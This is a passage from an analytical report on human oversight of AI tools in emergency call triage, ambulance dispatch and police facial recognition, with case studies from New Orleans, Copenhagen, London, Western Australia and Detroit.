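Three months of calls is also a fairly small sample for detecting a rare error. Carbyne says the tool triaged more than 3,500 events in a 90-day period. If the district reviewed 3,500 calls and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,200 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate and call volume, the tool would make about a dozen mistakes a year.

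Two further checks would find errors that the recordings can't show. The district already logs and records these calls, so it could compare each one with incidents reported nearby over the next hour. If someone reported a new crash a street away, the district would have reason to ring the caller and ask what they saw. It could also ring back a random sample of callers. At about 39 calls a day, sampling one in ten would mean about four call-backs, which would take a small part of the two hours of call-taker time that Fasold says the tool saves daily.

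Rob Lalka, a Tulane University professor quoted by IBTimes UK, objects that "if you get it wrong just once, someone's life is on the line". A queue without AI carries the same risk. A heart attack patient stuck behind 20 crash reports may die, and that death would be just as hard to trace to the queue. Carbyne says the tool gets distressed callers an answer up to 40 seconds sooner on average, but nobody independent has checked this claim. Fasold told Axios that if an AI mishandled a 911 call someone could die, and "we're never going to take that chance". The district does take that chance to a small extent, probably for a good reason, so it ought to measure the risk.

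The Orleans Parish Communication District may extend the tool beyond crash calls. The district told Fox News that it has tried the tool on other clusters of calls in a test environment. In the district's *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, Fasold promises not to add another category unless the district can ensure that the tool works.

### Emergency and non-emergency lines

The UK government supports AI triage of calls to 101, the police non-emergency number, to redirect callers who need a different agency, according to its *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 June 2026. It "does not currently support" police use of AI to answer 999 emergency calls. This is a policy position rather than a ban, since each chief officer decides how their force uses AI. The New Orleans tool would fall outside what the government supports, however narrow the conditions for its use.

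A rule based on the number dialled is easy to understand and enforce. But it relies on callers to choose the right number, and some people with an emergency will ring 101, perhaps because they don't want to make a fuss. An AI system answering 101 calls still has to recognise those emergencies.

Fairfax County, Virginia, tested a system of this kind on its non-emergency line in August 2025. Over 30% of calls in 2024 were simple questions or requests for information. The system worked in English and Spanish, and it answered questions or connected callers to the right department. Callers could also ask for a person. The county limited the test to calls that needed no police, fire or ambulance response, and planned a second phase in which the system would take reports of minor damage or of thefts from days earlier. The 30% suggests how much work the system might save, but the county did not report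 how often the system mistook an urgent call for a routine one.

### Dispatchers who receive correct alerts

New Orleans could instead have the agent flag a probable duplicate and leave the decision to a call-taker. This would use up some of the time the tool saves, and it would help only if call-takers made good use of the flags. The best evidence on whether they would comes from a randomised trial in Copenhagen's ambulance dispatch, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021).

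The investigators' model analyzed the audio of emergency calls and estimated every second how likely the patient's heart was to have stopped. When the estimate passed a threshold, a computer randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. The investigators then used a national registry to find the calls in which the patient had suffered a cardiac arrest, and compared how dispatchers had done on them with and without the alert.

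| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The comparison left out false alerts, so the model was right in all 654 calls, but dispatchers who saw its alerts still missed 22 cardiac arrests. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A rough calculation from the counts puts the effect on recognition between 2 percentage points worse and 7 points better.

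The dispatchers had some reason to be wary, because about 82% of the alerts were false. Across the whole trial, obeying every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests but required 1,519 more ambulance dispatches, or about 28 for each extra arrest. Many people would accept that for a chance to save a life, and it would have raised the number of emergency dispatches by only 2.7%. But the dispatchers saw the alerts one at a time and may not have known what the totals would be. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given the dispatchers more training.

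The model detected 85.0% of all cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) cites a later analysis which found that the arrests the model missed often involved language barriers, misleading descriptions of symptoms, or callers who reported normal breathing. No alert appears in those cases, so a dispatcher who waits for one will miss the arrest too.

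Lee and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026 and found only one other randomised trial. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,245 situations at two Swedish dispatch centres in which several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. In a random half of these, the dispatcher saw which patient a model rated at highest risk. The ambulance went first to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs measured later, in 68.3% of situations with the model and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%.

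The Swedish dispatchers followed the model 81% of the time. If they had always followed it, the figure for choice of patient would have been 72.2%, so on average their overrides made that choice worse. They may have been more willing to agree than the Danish dispatchers because one ambulance was leaving anyway, whereas accepting an alert in Copenhagen meant sending an ambulance and a doctor who might not be needed.

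The Swedish result is fragile. Spangler and colleagues ended the trial early so that it could go into a doctoral thesis, and they acknowledge that rerunning the random step that fills in missing data can change whether the main result is statistically significant. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated the randomisation when they didn't get the model's advice. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias, and have "some concerns" about the Danish one.

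## Stopping a person on a live facial recognition alert

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police want to find. An officer who acts on an alert can change a person's legal status, and often has only moments to decide before that person is lost in the crowd. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used the technology since 2016 and says it has helped officers make about 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

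### Choosing the place and the watchlist

The Metropolitan Police's current policy on live facial recognition took effect on 11 September 2024. The Met says on its website that the policy remains in force during a review, which it had expected to finish by March 2026. Holgate and Farbey (2026), the two judges who heard a High Court challenge to the policy, describe it in detail in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

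An officer who wants to use the cameras applies in writing to an authorising officer and attaches assessments of the effects on the local community, equality and data protection. The authorising officer can approve cameras at a crime or missing person hotspot, at an event or piece of national infrastructure that needs protection, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be. He or she must refuse if less intrusive means could achieve the same aim, or if the benefit doesn't justify the interference with people's rights. The authorising officer decides before anyone knows whom the police will stop, as a superintendent does when approving a road check.

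To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons with sides of 200 metres. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for the local command area. The Met estimates that hotspots cover 25% of London, but that it could physically place cameras in only 7.6% of the city. An expert for the people challenging the policy calculated that 62% of London was in a hotspot or on a route into one. The gap is smaller than it looks because the Met measured usable public space as a share of the whole city, including rivers and back gardens, while the expert's figure apparently covered only roads.

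The watchlist for a crime hotspot can include people suspected of the kinds of offence common there or of serious crimes anywhere, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders. According to Computer Weekly, the Met draws up a "bespoke" list less than 24 hours before each deployment and deletes it immediately afterwards. Across 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the lists averaged 15,537 people, and the cameras processed the faces of 1.7 million people.

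The Met's records for 2023 and 2024 also show watchlists of the same size used at different places. Holgate and Farbey agreed that coincidence couldn't easily explain this, but they drew no legal conclusion because the claimants hadn't properly raised the point. If the police reuse a list, the authorising officer mainly decides where to deploy the cameras and has little say in whom they look for.

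### What the officer sees and must check

The software converts each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the images on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a threshold triggers an alert. The Met used a threshold of 0.6 until June 2024 and has used 0.64 since 25 July that year. The score measures resemblance, so 0.64 doesn't mean a 64% chance that the images show the same person.

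In 2023 tests by the National Physical Laboratory, at a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly matched about one face in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000 people, and one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000. An authorising officer who approves a list ten times as long therefore accepts roughly ten times as many false alerts.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. Nobody notices these misses when they happen, so only a test can measure them. Essex Police use different software, which recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist in a National Physical Laboratory test but just over half in a Cambridge University evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

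If a face triggers no alert, the system blurs it on the operator's screen and immediately deletes the numbers derived from it. If a face does trigger an alert, a specially trained engagement officer compares the camera image with the watchlist image and decides whether the match is plausible. The officer must consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have caused a false alert.

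The Met's instructions say that a stop "must not be an automatic consequence" of an alert, but that the "general expectation" is that officers will engage with the person. An officer who lets the person go is therefore departing from what the force expects, and has to make that choice quickly from two photographs.

Under the policy, an alert alone should not count as sufficient grounds for an arrest, search or detention. Before using any power over the person, officers should make enough further enquiries to satisfy themselves that they have grounds. An exception applies if the person won't cooperate and the officer honestly believes that an arrest or detention can't wait. The officer must then make the enquiries as soon as reasonably practicable and review the decision.

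The further enquiries are the most valuable part of this procedure. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* points out that a person who looks at the same photographs as the computer adds no independent evidence. A name, a passport or a police record can tell apart two men who look alike.

### The stop of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024, under the Met's previous policy, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after cameras near London Bridge matched him with an image of his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breaching bail. The brother was on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

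The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list. They still questioned him and made him prove who he was, and when he refused to give his fingerprints they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after checking police records about his brother and seeing a photograph of his passport on his phone. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group behind his case, says this took almost 30 minutes (*Met police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*).

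The officers' doubts should have changed how they treated him. People in England are generally free to walk away from police questions unless an officer has grounds to detain them, but few would try to leave with several officers around them. Once the officers suspected a mistake, they only had to work out whether they could settle it without compulsion. Threatening to arrest someone for refusing fingerprints puts the burden of correcting the computer's error on the person it misidentified.

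The Met recorded 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, and in four of them officers had no contact with the person. Comparing the images therefore prevented at most a third of the possible mistaken stops, and perhaps fewer, because some of those four people may have walked off before officers reached them. Twelve cases are too few to estimate reliably how often officers reject a false alert from the images alone.

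The Met's figures fit with earlier research by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who observed the force's early trials and in 2019 reported a "presumption to intervene". According to Computer Weekly's summary, officers tended to approach people the system had flagged even when those people did not match the watchlist.

This is a form of automation bias, but speaking to someone can also be a sensible way of checking. If two faces are hard to tell apart, a polite question will settle the person's identity better than looking at a phone for longer. During the Met's trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, more than 470,000 people walked past and there was one false alert. Officers spoke to that person and then let them leave, according to Sky News' *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*. Whether a mistaken stop is a small nuisance or a serious intrusion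 depends mostly on what happens in the next few minutes, so forces could record how long each one lasted and what the officers demanded.

### Western Australia's trial and its two error rates

The Western Australia Police Force tested live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Its proposal, *Overt Live Facial Recognition (OLFR)*, drew mainly on the Met's model. A superintendent or more senior officer had to approve each deployment, and officers had to check every alert before acting. The force also adopted a rule that an alert alone is not grounds for making an arrest or using any other police power.

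Eurasia Review reports that Western Australia Police Force's interim figures included eight incorrect alerts. The force's final figures, in *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, included nine. Both times, the force expressed the errors as a percentage of all faces scanned, which gives a very small number.

| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | About 905,000 | 1,380,882 |
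| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Arrests | 79 | 122 |

An officer who has just received an alert is dealing with someone the system has picked out, so the relevant figure is the share of alerts that are wrong. In the first three months, that was about one in 26. The share of scanned faces that wrongly trigger an alert is useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the van, or to a superintendent estimating how many innocent people a deployment will affect.

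Police forces can rank in opposite orders on false alerts per face and on the share of alerts that are false. Between January and 10 September 2024, the Met had one false alert for every 33,435 faces, more than four times the rate in Western Australia. But only 2.1% of the Met's alerts were false, a lower share than in Western Australia, because its cameras produced an alert about once every 700 faces, compared with once every 4,700 in Western Australia.

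The share of alerts that are wrong also changes with the crowd. At the Perth Royal Show, the Australian cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, or about one for every 15,000 faces. The force doesn't say how many were incorrect. If false alerts occurred at the same rate per face as in the whole trial, one or two of the 15 were wrong, or about one in ten. The software would have been no worse at the show, but there were fewer people for it to find. An officer at a family event should therefore be more sceptical of an alert than one outside a railway station where wanted people often pass.

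There are good reasons for the rule against treating an alert as reasonable suspicion without a further check, even when alerts are right about 96% of the time. That figure is an average across people in very different situations, and a man whose brother is on the watchlist may trigger a false alert every time he passes a camera. A correct match may also give no reason for an arrest. Half of the Australian alerts, 146 of 292, led officers to registered sex offenders, and being on the register is not an offence. The further check also takes little effort, since the officer is already standing in front of the person and can ask their name.

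Officers may stop checking alerts carefully because mistakes are rare. Nine incorrect alerts in 100 deployments is about one every 11 deployments, so an officer could work for weeks without seeing one. By contrast, nearly all the gun alerts that staff reviewed in Baltimore County were mistakes.

The state's information commissioner also objected to the trial, arguing that police collect information about everyone they scan, however briefly they keep it, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. The police are now evaluating the trial internally.

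### Mobile Fortify

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents can photograph someone's face with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which searches government databases and returns a name and other details. The technology news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025, using leaked emails. The agent in the street chooses whom to scan, whereas a London deployment begins with an application to a senior officer.

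In October 2025, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that ICE officials had described an apparent match in the agency's facial recognition app as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they also claimed that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is not a citizen. This is a political opponent's account of what officials said, which is weaker evidence than a written policy.

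The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, has publicly defended the app as lawful and said it uses a high matching threshold. The department also wrote, in an internal privacy document obtained by 404 Media, that people cannot decline a scan. Neither statement confirms the congressman's account. In January 2026, 404 Media reported a border official's testimony that the app had returned two different names for the same detained woman.

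If the congressman's account is accurate, agents are treating a resemblance as proof of identity, and then the record attached to that identity as proof of immigration status. Even if the face match is correct, the record could be out of date, for example because the person has since become a citizen. A birth certificate is independent evidence of whether someone is a citizen. In London, a photograph of a passport helped end Shaun Thompson's stop, but an agent following the alleged ICE rule could have disregarded it.

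British police have begun to use phone searches too. The Met has announced a six-month trial in which a small number of trained officers, on the street and in custody, can use facial recognition to identify someone or to help assess whether a detainee poses a risk. An officer chooses the person before the search, so the Met's rules about hotspots don't limit these searches in the same way, and the officer's reason for choosing that person matters much more.

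### What the courts have decided about discretion

Edward Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, brought the first successful challenge to police use of live facial recognition. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force's use of it breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights because it was not "in accordance with the law". South Wales Police had left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category was people about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could have covered almost anybody, and the force had no criteria for choosing locations.

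The judges also found that the force had not properly assessed the risks to personal data and had breached its duty to consider equality (Tomlinson, 2020, *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*). But they did not consider the scanning itself disproportionate. In their view, the effect on someone who was scanned but not stopped was negligible, and it did not become more serious because thousands of others were scanned too.

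*Bridges* required clear rules but not strict ones. Bridges's barrister argued that police should need a reasonable suspicion that the people they sought would be at the location, and that watchlists should contain only serious criminals. Neither the Court of Appeal nor the lower court considered those limits necessary.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, then challenged the Met's 2024 policy, arguing that it still let officers use live facial recognition in almost any busy part of London. Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They said the legal question was whether the policy allowed arbitrary decisions, meaning decisions made on a whim, and that a power can be broad without being arbitrary. They found that the rules on purpose, watchlists and locations together limited officers' discretion, as did the duty to consider proportionality.

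*The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) notes that the case was framed so narrowly that it left significant questions unanswered. The claimants did not ask the judges to decide whether any particular deployment was proportionate. The judges also did not decide whether the officers at London Bridge had treated Thompson lawfully, because the Met had already agreed to pay him a settlement. English courts have therefore examined in some depth how the police choose locations and watchlists, but these two cases provide little guidance on how sure an officer must be before stopping someone.

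Big Brother Watch is raising money for an appeal while the Met expands its use of the cameras. The Met first used them at a protest operation in May 2026, according to Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* (2026). It also plans to install fixed cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Officers will monitor these remotely, with colleagues on the ground during each deployment. This could mean that one person examines the two images and another makes the stop. The arrangement would help if the first could tell the second about any doubts, but it would do harm if the second were told only that there was a "match".

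### The planned law and the demand for judges

No act of Parliament deals specifically with live facial recognition. Police rely on their general powers and on human rights, equality and data protection law. In November 2026 the Home Office announced plans for a dedicated law and an independent regulator (Biometric Update, *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*). The law would require deployments to be proportionate and based on intelligence. Forces would have to show through independent tests that their software does not discriminate by age, sex or race. The regulator could pause deployments and would be consulted on a new code of practice.

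A power to pause deployments would be useful when a fault affects many people. Essex Police suspended their own system in March 2026 over risks to accuracy and fairness, and a regulator could order a reluctant force to do the same. But a pause comes after the problem has appeared, and none of the measures announced so far would require anyone outside the police to approve a deployment beforehand.

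Earlier in the year, twelve organisations, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, had called for such approval in a joint statement reported in Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. They asked for a judge or independent administrative authority to authorise every deployment, as European Union law already requires in most cases. They also want police to show that each person on the watchlist will be at the location and that other ways of finding them have failed. Under their proposals, police could use the cameras only for threats to life, serious offences, and searches for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking. If Parliament adopted these proposals, it would impose much stricter versions of the limits that the courts declined to read into human rights law in *Bridges*.

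The number of applications need not be a serious obstacle. The Met's 130 deployments over eight months come to about 16 a month, though the total will rise as it adds cameras. The harder problem is that a judge would depend on what the police put in the application, much as a magistrate does with a search warrant. A judge could still do a lot of good by asking why a list needed 15,000 names, because a shorter list produces fewer false alerts.

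This might not have protected Thompson. His brother was wanted over a serious allegation, so he could have qualified even for a short list. The police would also have needed evidence that his brother would be near London Bridge that day. Without that evidence, they would have left his brother's picture off the list, and Thompson would have walked past the cameras without triggering an alert. But if the police had it, a judge might well have approved the deployment, and Thompson would still have depended on the officers who stopped him to act on their doubts.

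## Arrests based on a retrospective face match in Detroit and England

Retrospective facial recognition compares a recorded image of an unknown person with a database of stored faces. Police use it after a crime, often on a still from a security camera, so they have far more time to check a match than an officer who gets a live alert about a passer-by. In Robert Williams's case, ten months passed between the search that produced his name and his arrest near Detroit in January 2020. Several people approved a step during that time, but the police still arrested him for a theft he had nothing to do with.

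### How Robert Williams became a suspect

The *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives the most detailed account of the case. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, and the University of Michigan's law school filed it for Williams. Detroit later settled without admitting liability, so no trial tested the allegations about individual officers.

On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. He was there for two minutes, mostly with his back to the cameras. A salesperson talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds in good light, and was probably the best witness the police could have had.

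The Detroit police did nothing for five months. Then Detective Levan Adams requested a face search using a still from the footage. The man's face in the still was dark, blurred, turned away and partly hidden by the cap. The Michigan State Police ran the search and named Williams as a lead because the still resembled the photograph on his expired driving licence. The state also held his newer licence photograph, but the search did not return it as a likely match. This was a reason to doubt the lead, because if Williams had been the thief, the newer photograph should normally have resembled the still too.

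The lead report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not probable cause for an arrest. It left out the similarity score and the other possible matches, and the Detroit police did not ask for them.

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. He put Williams's current licence photograph among five others and tried to show them to the shop's staff, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. He then turned to Katherine Johnston, a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the footage. Detective Steve Posey, who ran the line-up with Bussa, told her that facial recognition had already produced a match. She compared the photographs with a still she had brought and picked Williams while both detectives stood beside her.

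Bussa wrote his request for an arrest warrant the same day. He reported a facial recognition "hit" and Johnston's identification. He did not mention that she was not an eyewitness, that she had known about the match, or that the image was poor.

| Date in 2019 | Who | Decision | What they had seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Detective Levan Adams | Chose a still and asked for a search | The shop's footage |
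| 8–11 March | Rathe Yager, crime intelligence analyst | Forwarded the request to the state police | The still |
| 11 March | Michigan State Police | Returned Williams's name as a lead | The still and the search results |
| 30 July | Katherine Johnston, security contractor | Picked Williams from six photographs | The footage, and a still during the line-up |
| 30 July | Detective Donald Bussa | Asked for an arrest warrant | The footage, the lead report and the line-up |
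| 30–31 July | Sergeant Ray Saati | Approved the request | Bussa's written request |
| 24 August | Wayne County Prosecutor's Office | Let Bussa apply for the warrant | The written request, without the footage |
| 25 August | A magistrate | Issued the warrant | The written request, without the footage |

The people with the most authority over the case had seen the least of the evidence. Saati worked in the timekeeping office and had no investigative experience. Bussa asked him to sign because none of Bussa's own supervisors was in the office that day, although the case had already waited months and could have waited until morning. The prosecutor and the magistrate were independent of the police, but neither could see how bad the image was.

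The police also had evidence that pointed away from Williams. Bussa believed the thief had probably stolen from other shops, and the number plate the police had from those thefts had no connection with Williams. At the time of the Shinola theft, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit. According to the ACLU, Bussa never checked where Williams had been.

Officers arrested Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. By then the Detroit police had introduced peer review of face matches and banned the technology in investigations of non-violent thefts, but they had not applied the new rules to existing leads.

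### Why a line-up built from a match proves so little

The case against Williams consisted of a computer match and an identification by a person, and the identification depended on the match.

A face search picks out the people in a database who most resemble an image, so anyone it wrongly identifies probably looks unusually like the culprit. The detective then puts that person's photograph among those of five others, who were chosen only because they fit the general description. An honest witness with an imperfect memory will tend to choose the lookalike.

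Suppose, for illustration, that the police have the right suspect half the time and that a witness picks out a guilty suspect in 70% of line-ups. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five people in the line-up do, the witness might pick him 5% of the time, and an identification would raise the chance that the police have the right man from 50% to about 93%. But if software found the innocent suspect because he looks like the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time, and an identification would raise the chance only to about 58%.

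Johnston's identification was even weaker evidence. She had no memory of the thief and was repeating the computer's comparison, using an image from the same footage. So she was likely to find the two faces similar whether or not Williams was the thief.

Corroboration can't come from the match itself, so one way to test a piece of evidence is to ask whether it would probably have been different if the match were wrong. A fingerprint from the shop and phone records that place the suspect nearby both pass this test, but a line-up mostly doesn't.

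Genuine eyewitnesses can make the same mistake as Johnston. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, on suspicion of robbery and carjacking and held her for 11 hours, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026). Her lawsuit says that the robbery victim picked her from a photo line-up after a face search suggested her. Detroit police also wrongly arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 after facial recognition misidentified him. All three people arrested are Black.

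### Detroit's conditions for line-ups and arrests

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and to follow new rules. The full settlement is attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). A case that begins with a face search now has to pass these checks:

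1. An examiner in the Crime Intelligence Unit checks the request. The crime must be a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion, and the examiner must reject an image that is too poor to search.
2. If the examiner finds a lead, a second examiner and a supervisor from the unit must agree with it. All three sign.
3. Before a photo line-up, a supervisor makes sure that reliable, independent evidence suggests that the suspect committed the crime. The face match doesn't count.
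4. Before an arrest or a request for a warrant, the investigator gets written approval from their own commanding officer and from the commanding officer of Investigative Operations.

The police may not arrest someone or ask for a warrant based only on a match and a line-up identification. They also need "additional independent reliable evidence". The directive gives phone data, eyewitness testimony, a timeline and DNA as examples of other ways to establish probable cause. The evidence that justified holding the line-up can probably count towards this requirement, since it is independent of both the match and the identification.

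The conditions for the line-up itself would have prohibited nearly everything that happened with Johnston. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may take part. The officer showing the photographs must not know which person is the suspect and must show the photographs one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness about the face search. The witness records how confident they are, and the police normally film the procedure.

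Line-ups also can't include an image from a face search. This adds little protection by itself, because a different photograph of a lookalike still looks like the culprit. Bussa had used a different photograph of Williams from the one the search found. Requiring independent evidence before the line-up is much more important, because it should keep most innocent lookalikes out of line-ups.

The magistrate will also see more information, because investigators must attach the lead report to any request for a warrant for a person it names. The report, or the vetting form that goes with it, must show the original image and any edited version, list anything that might make the result unreliable, and give the date of the matching photograph. It must also state how many other photographs of the same person were in the database. In Williams's case, somebody who saw that number might have asked why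 the software had not matched his newer photograph.

These rules add signatures, but a sergeant, a prosecutor's office and a magistrate had already signed in Williams's case. The bigger change is that the rules tell each person what to look for. The approval form could be stricter about this. It has boxes for the further evidence behind an arrest, including DNA and fingerprint matches, phone records and "Witness Statements", and each commanding officer then chooses "approved" or "denied". A busy commander could tick the witness box for an identification that came straight from the face match. Adding a question about how the witness came to know the suspect's face would make this harder.

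The settlement also required Detroit police to audit every case since February 2017 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a face match. They must tell the prosecutor about any case in which the only support for the arrest or warrant was a match, or a match and a line-up. Prosecutors may then pass the information to defence lawyers (ACLU, 2024). Until June 2028, the federal court can enforce the settlement and the police may not propose weaker rules.

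### What the examiners' signatures are worth

Two of Detroit's signatures come from examiners who have compared the faces themselves. Most people are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a photograph and a list of similar faces the software had selected from a large passport database, and had to decide whether the same person appeared in the list. They made errors on more than half of the trials with adult faces.

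In a second experiment, the researchers compared students with passport officers who used the system in their daily work. The two groups did equally well, so years of using the software had apparently done little to improve the officers' ability to compare faces. Specialist facial examiners with extensive training did 20 percentage points better but still made many errors. The test images were passport photographs, which are much clearer than the still from the Shinola shop.

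A second opinion also helps less if the second person knows what the first one decided. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some were first told whether the faces had been judged a match, supposedly by a computer or another person. They could tell which pairs matched as well as the other volunteers could, but the earlier verdict shifted their ratings towards agreement by a full step on the scale. It made no difference whether the verdict supposedly came from a computer or a person.

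Volunteers in an experiment have less at stake than a police examiner. Even so, it is odd that Detroit requires a blind procedure for witnesses but not for its second examiner, who may know that a colleague has already found a match. The unit could easily fix this by giving the second examiner the original image and several candidates, without marking the one the first examiner chose.

### Nine searches in a year

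Detroit police made 136 face searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, according to Biometric Update, citing BridgeDetroit. Of the nine searches in 2025, three were in murder cases, three in aggravated assault cases and two in robbery cases. Only one of the nine produced a lead. All nine were for Black males, so any racial bias in the software would affect the same group as the three known wrongful arrests.

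The June 2024 settlement probably contributed to this fall, but searches were already falling before then. The police chief had also tightened the rules in August 2023, after Woodruff's case, by requiring other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime".

The figures also cannot show that the new rules prevent wrongful arrests. Only three such arrests became public in years when the police made far more searches, so nine searches would probably have produced no known wrongful arrest even under the old rules.

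The rate of one lead from nine searches doesn't measure accuracy either. The lead could be wrong, and in some of the other eight searches the examiners may have rightly refused to name a lookalike, or the culprit's photograph may not have been in the database.

Victoria Camille, a member of the city's Board of Police Commissioners, welcomed the fall in searches and told BridgeDetroit that she wanted the technology kept for "the last resort". She may be right, but some of the searches that detectives did not request might have helped to solve a murder or a rape. To find out, the police would have to count the unsolved serious cases in which detectives had a usable image but did not request a search.

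### The English rule and the arrest of Alvi Choudhury

Police in England and Wales search for faces far more often. An investigator sends the image to a trained user, who compares it with custody photographs on the Police National Database, according to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition*. The software lists the most similar faces, and the trained user checks for a match before passing any match to the investigator. The UK government's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* explains that all 43 territorial forces contribute to the database, which has offered face searches since 2013. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology says it holds over 16.5 million facial records.

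The investigator is then supposed to find corroboration before acting. The police call a match "intelligence", meaning that it suggests where to look but is not evidence of who committed the crime. This resembles Detroit's rule, but it comes from police guidance, and no court order requires it.

An English arrest also involves fewer people, because a constable can usually make one without a warrant or anyone else's approval. If the investigator skips the further enquiries, the first independent person to consider the case may be the custody officer, after the suspect has been taken to the police station.

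Alvi Choudhury, 26, was at home in Southampton when police arrested him for a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police's software had matched him to security footage of another man of South Asian heritage, the New Statesman reports. Choudhury said he had never been to Milton Keynes. The police held him for nine hours, according to Big Brother Watch.

Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, told the magazine that Thames Valley has about 40 trained "super recognisers", officers with an exceptional memory for faces, and that nobody consulted them before the arrest. Neville still trains these officers, so he has an interest in forces using them more, but the passport experiments support his view that it matters who compares the faces. He also complains that any officer can sign off a match after basic training. The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice requires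 "human intervention" before a face match leads to a decision about somebody, but gives forces wide discretion over who checks the match.

A super recogniser might have prevented Choudhury's arrest by noticing that he was a different man. But even an excellent comparison of two photographs isn't corroboration, because some people look alike. The police could have looked for a link between Choudhury and Milton Keynes, or asked him to come in for a voluntary interview. The distance between Southampton and Milton Keynes alone didn't rule him out, but it was a good reason to question him before arresting him.

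There is a case for arresting first, because a burglar who knows that the police are interested in him may get rid of stolen goods, and an arrest can give officers powers to search his home. This argument is stronger the day after a burglary than some weeks later. Even so, an officer can check a suspect's movements without telling him.

### What the inspectors found in 2026

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) published an inspection of retrospective facial recognition in November 2026, a year after the Home Secretary asked for one. In March and April 2026, inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven forces (the Metropolitan Police, British Transport Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey), according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. They also analysed national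 data on audits and public opinion.

Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match, but some less experienced ones did not know that a match was intelligence. The inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* also attributes this to poor training and support, and to wide differences between forces' policies.

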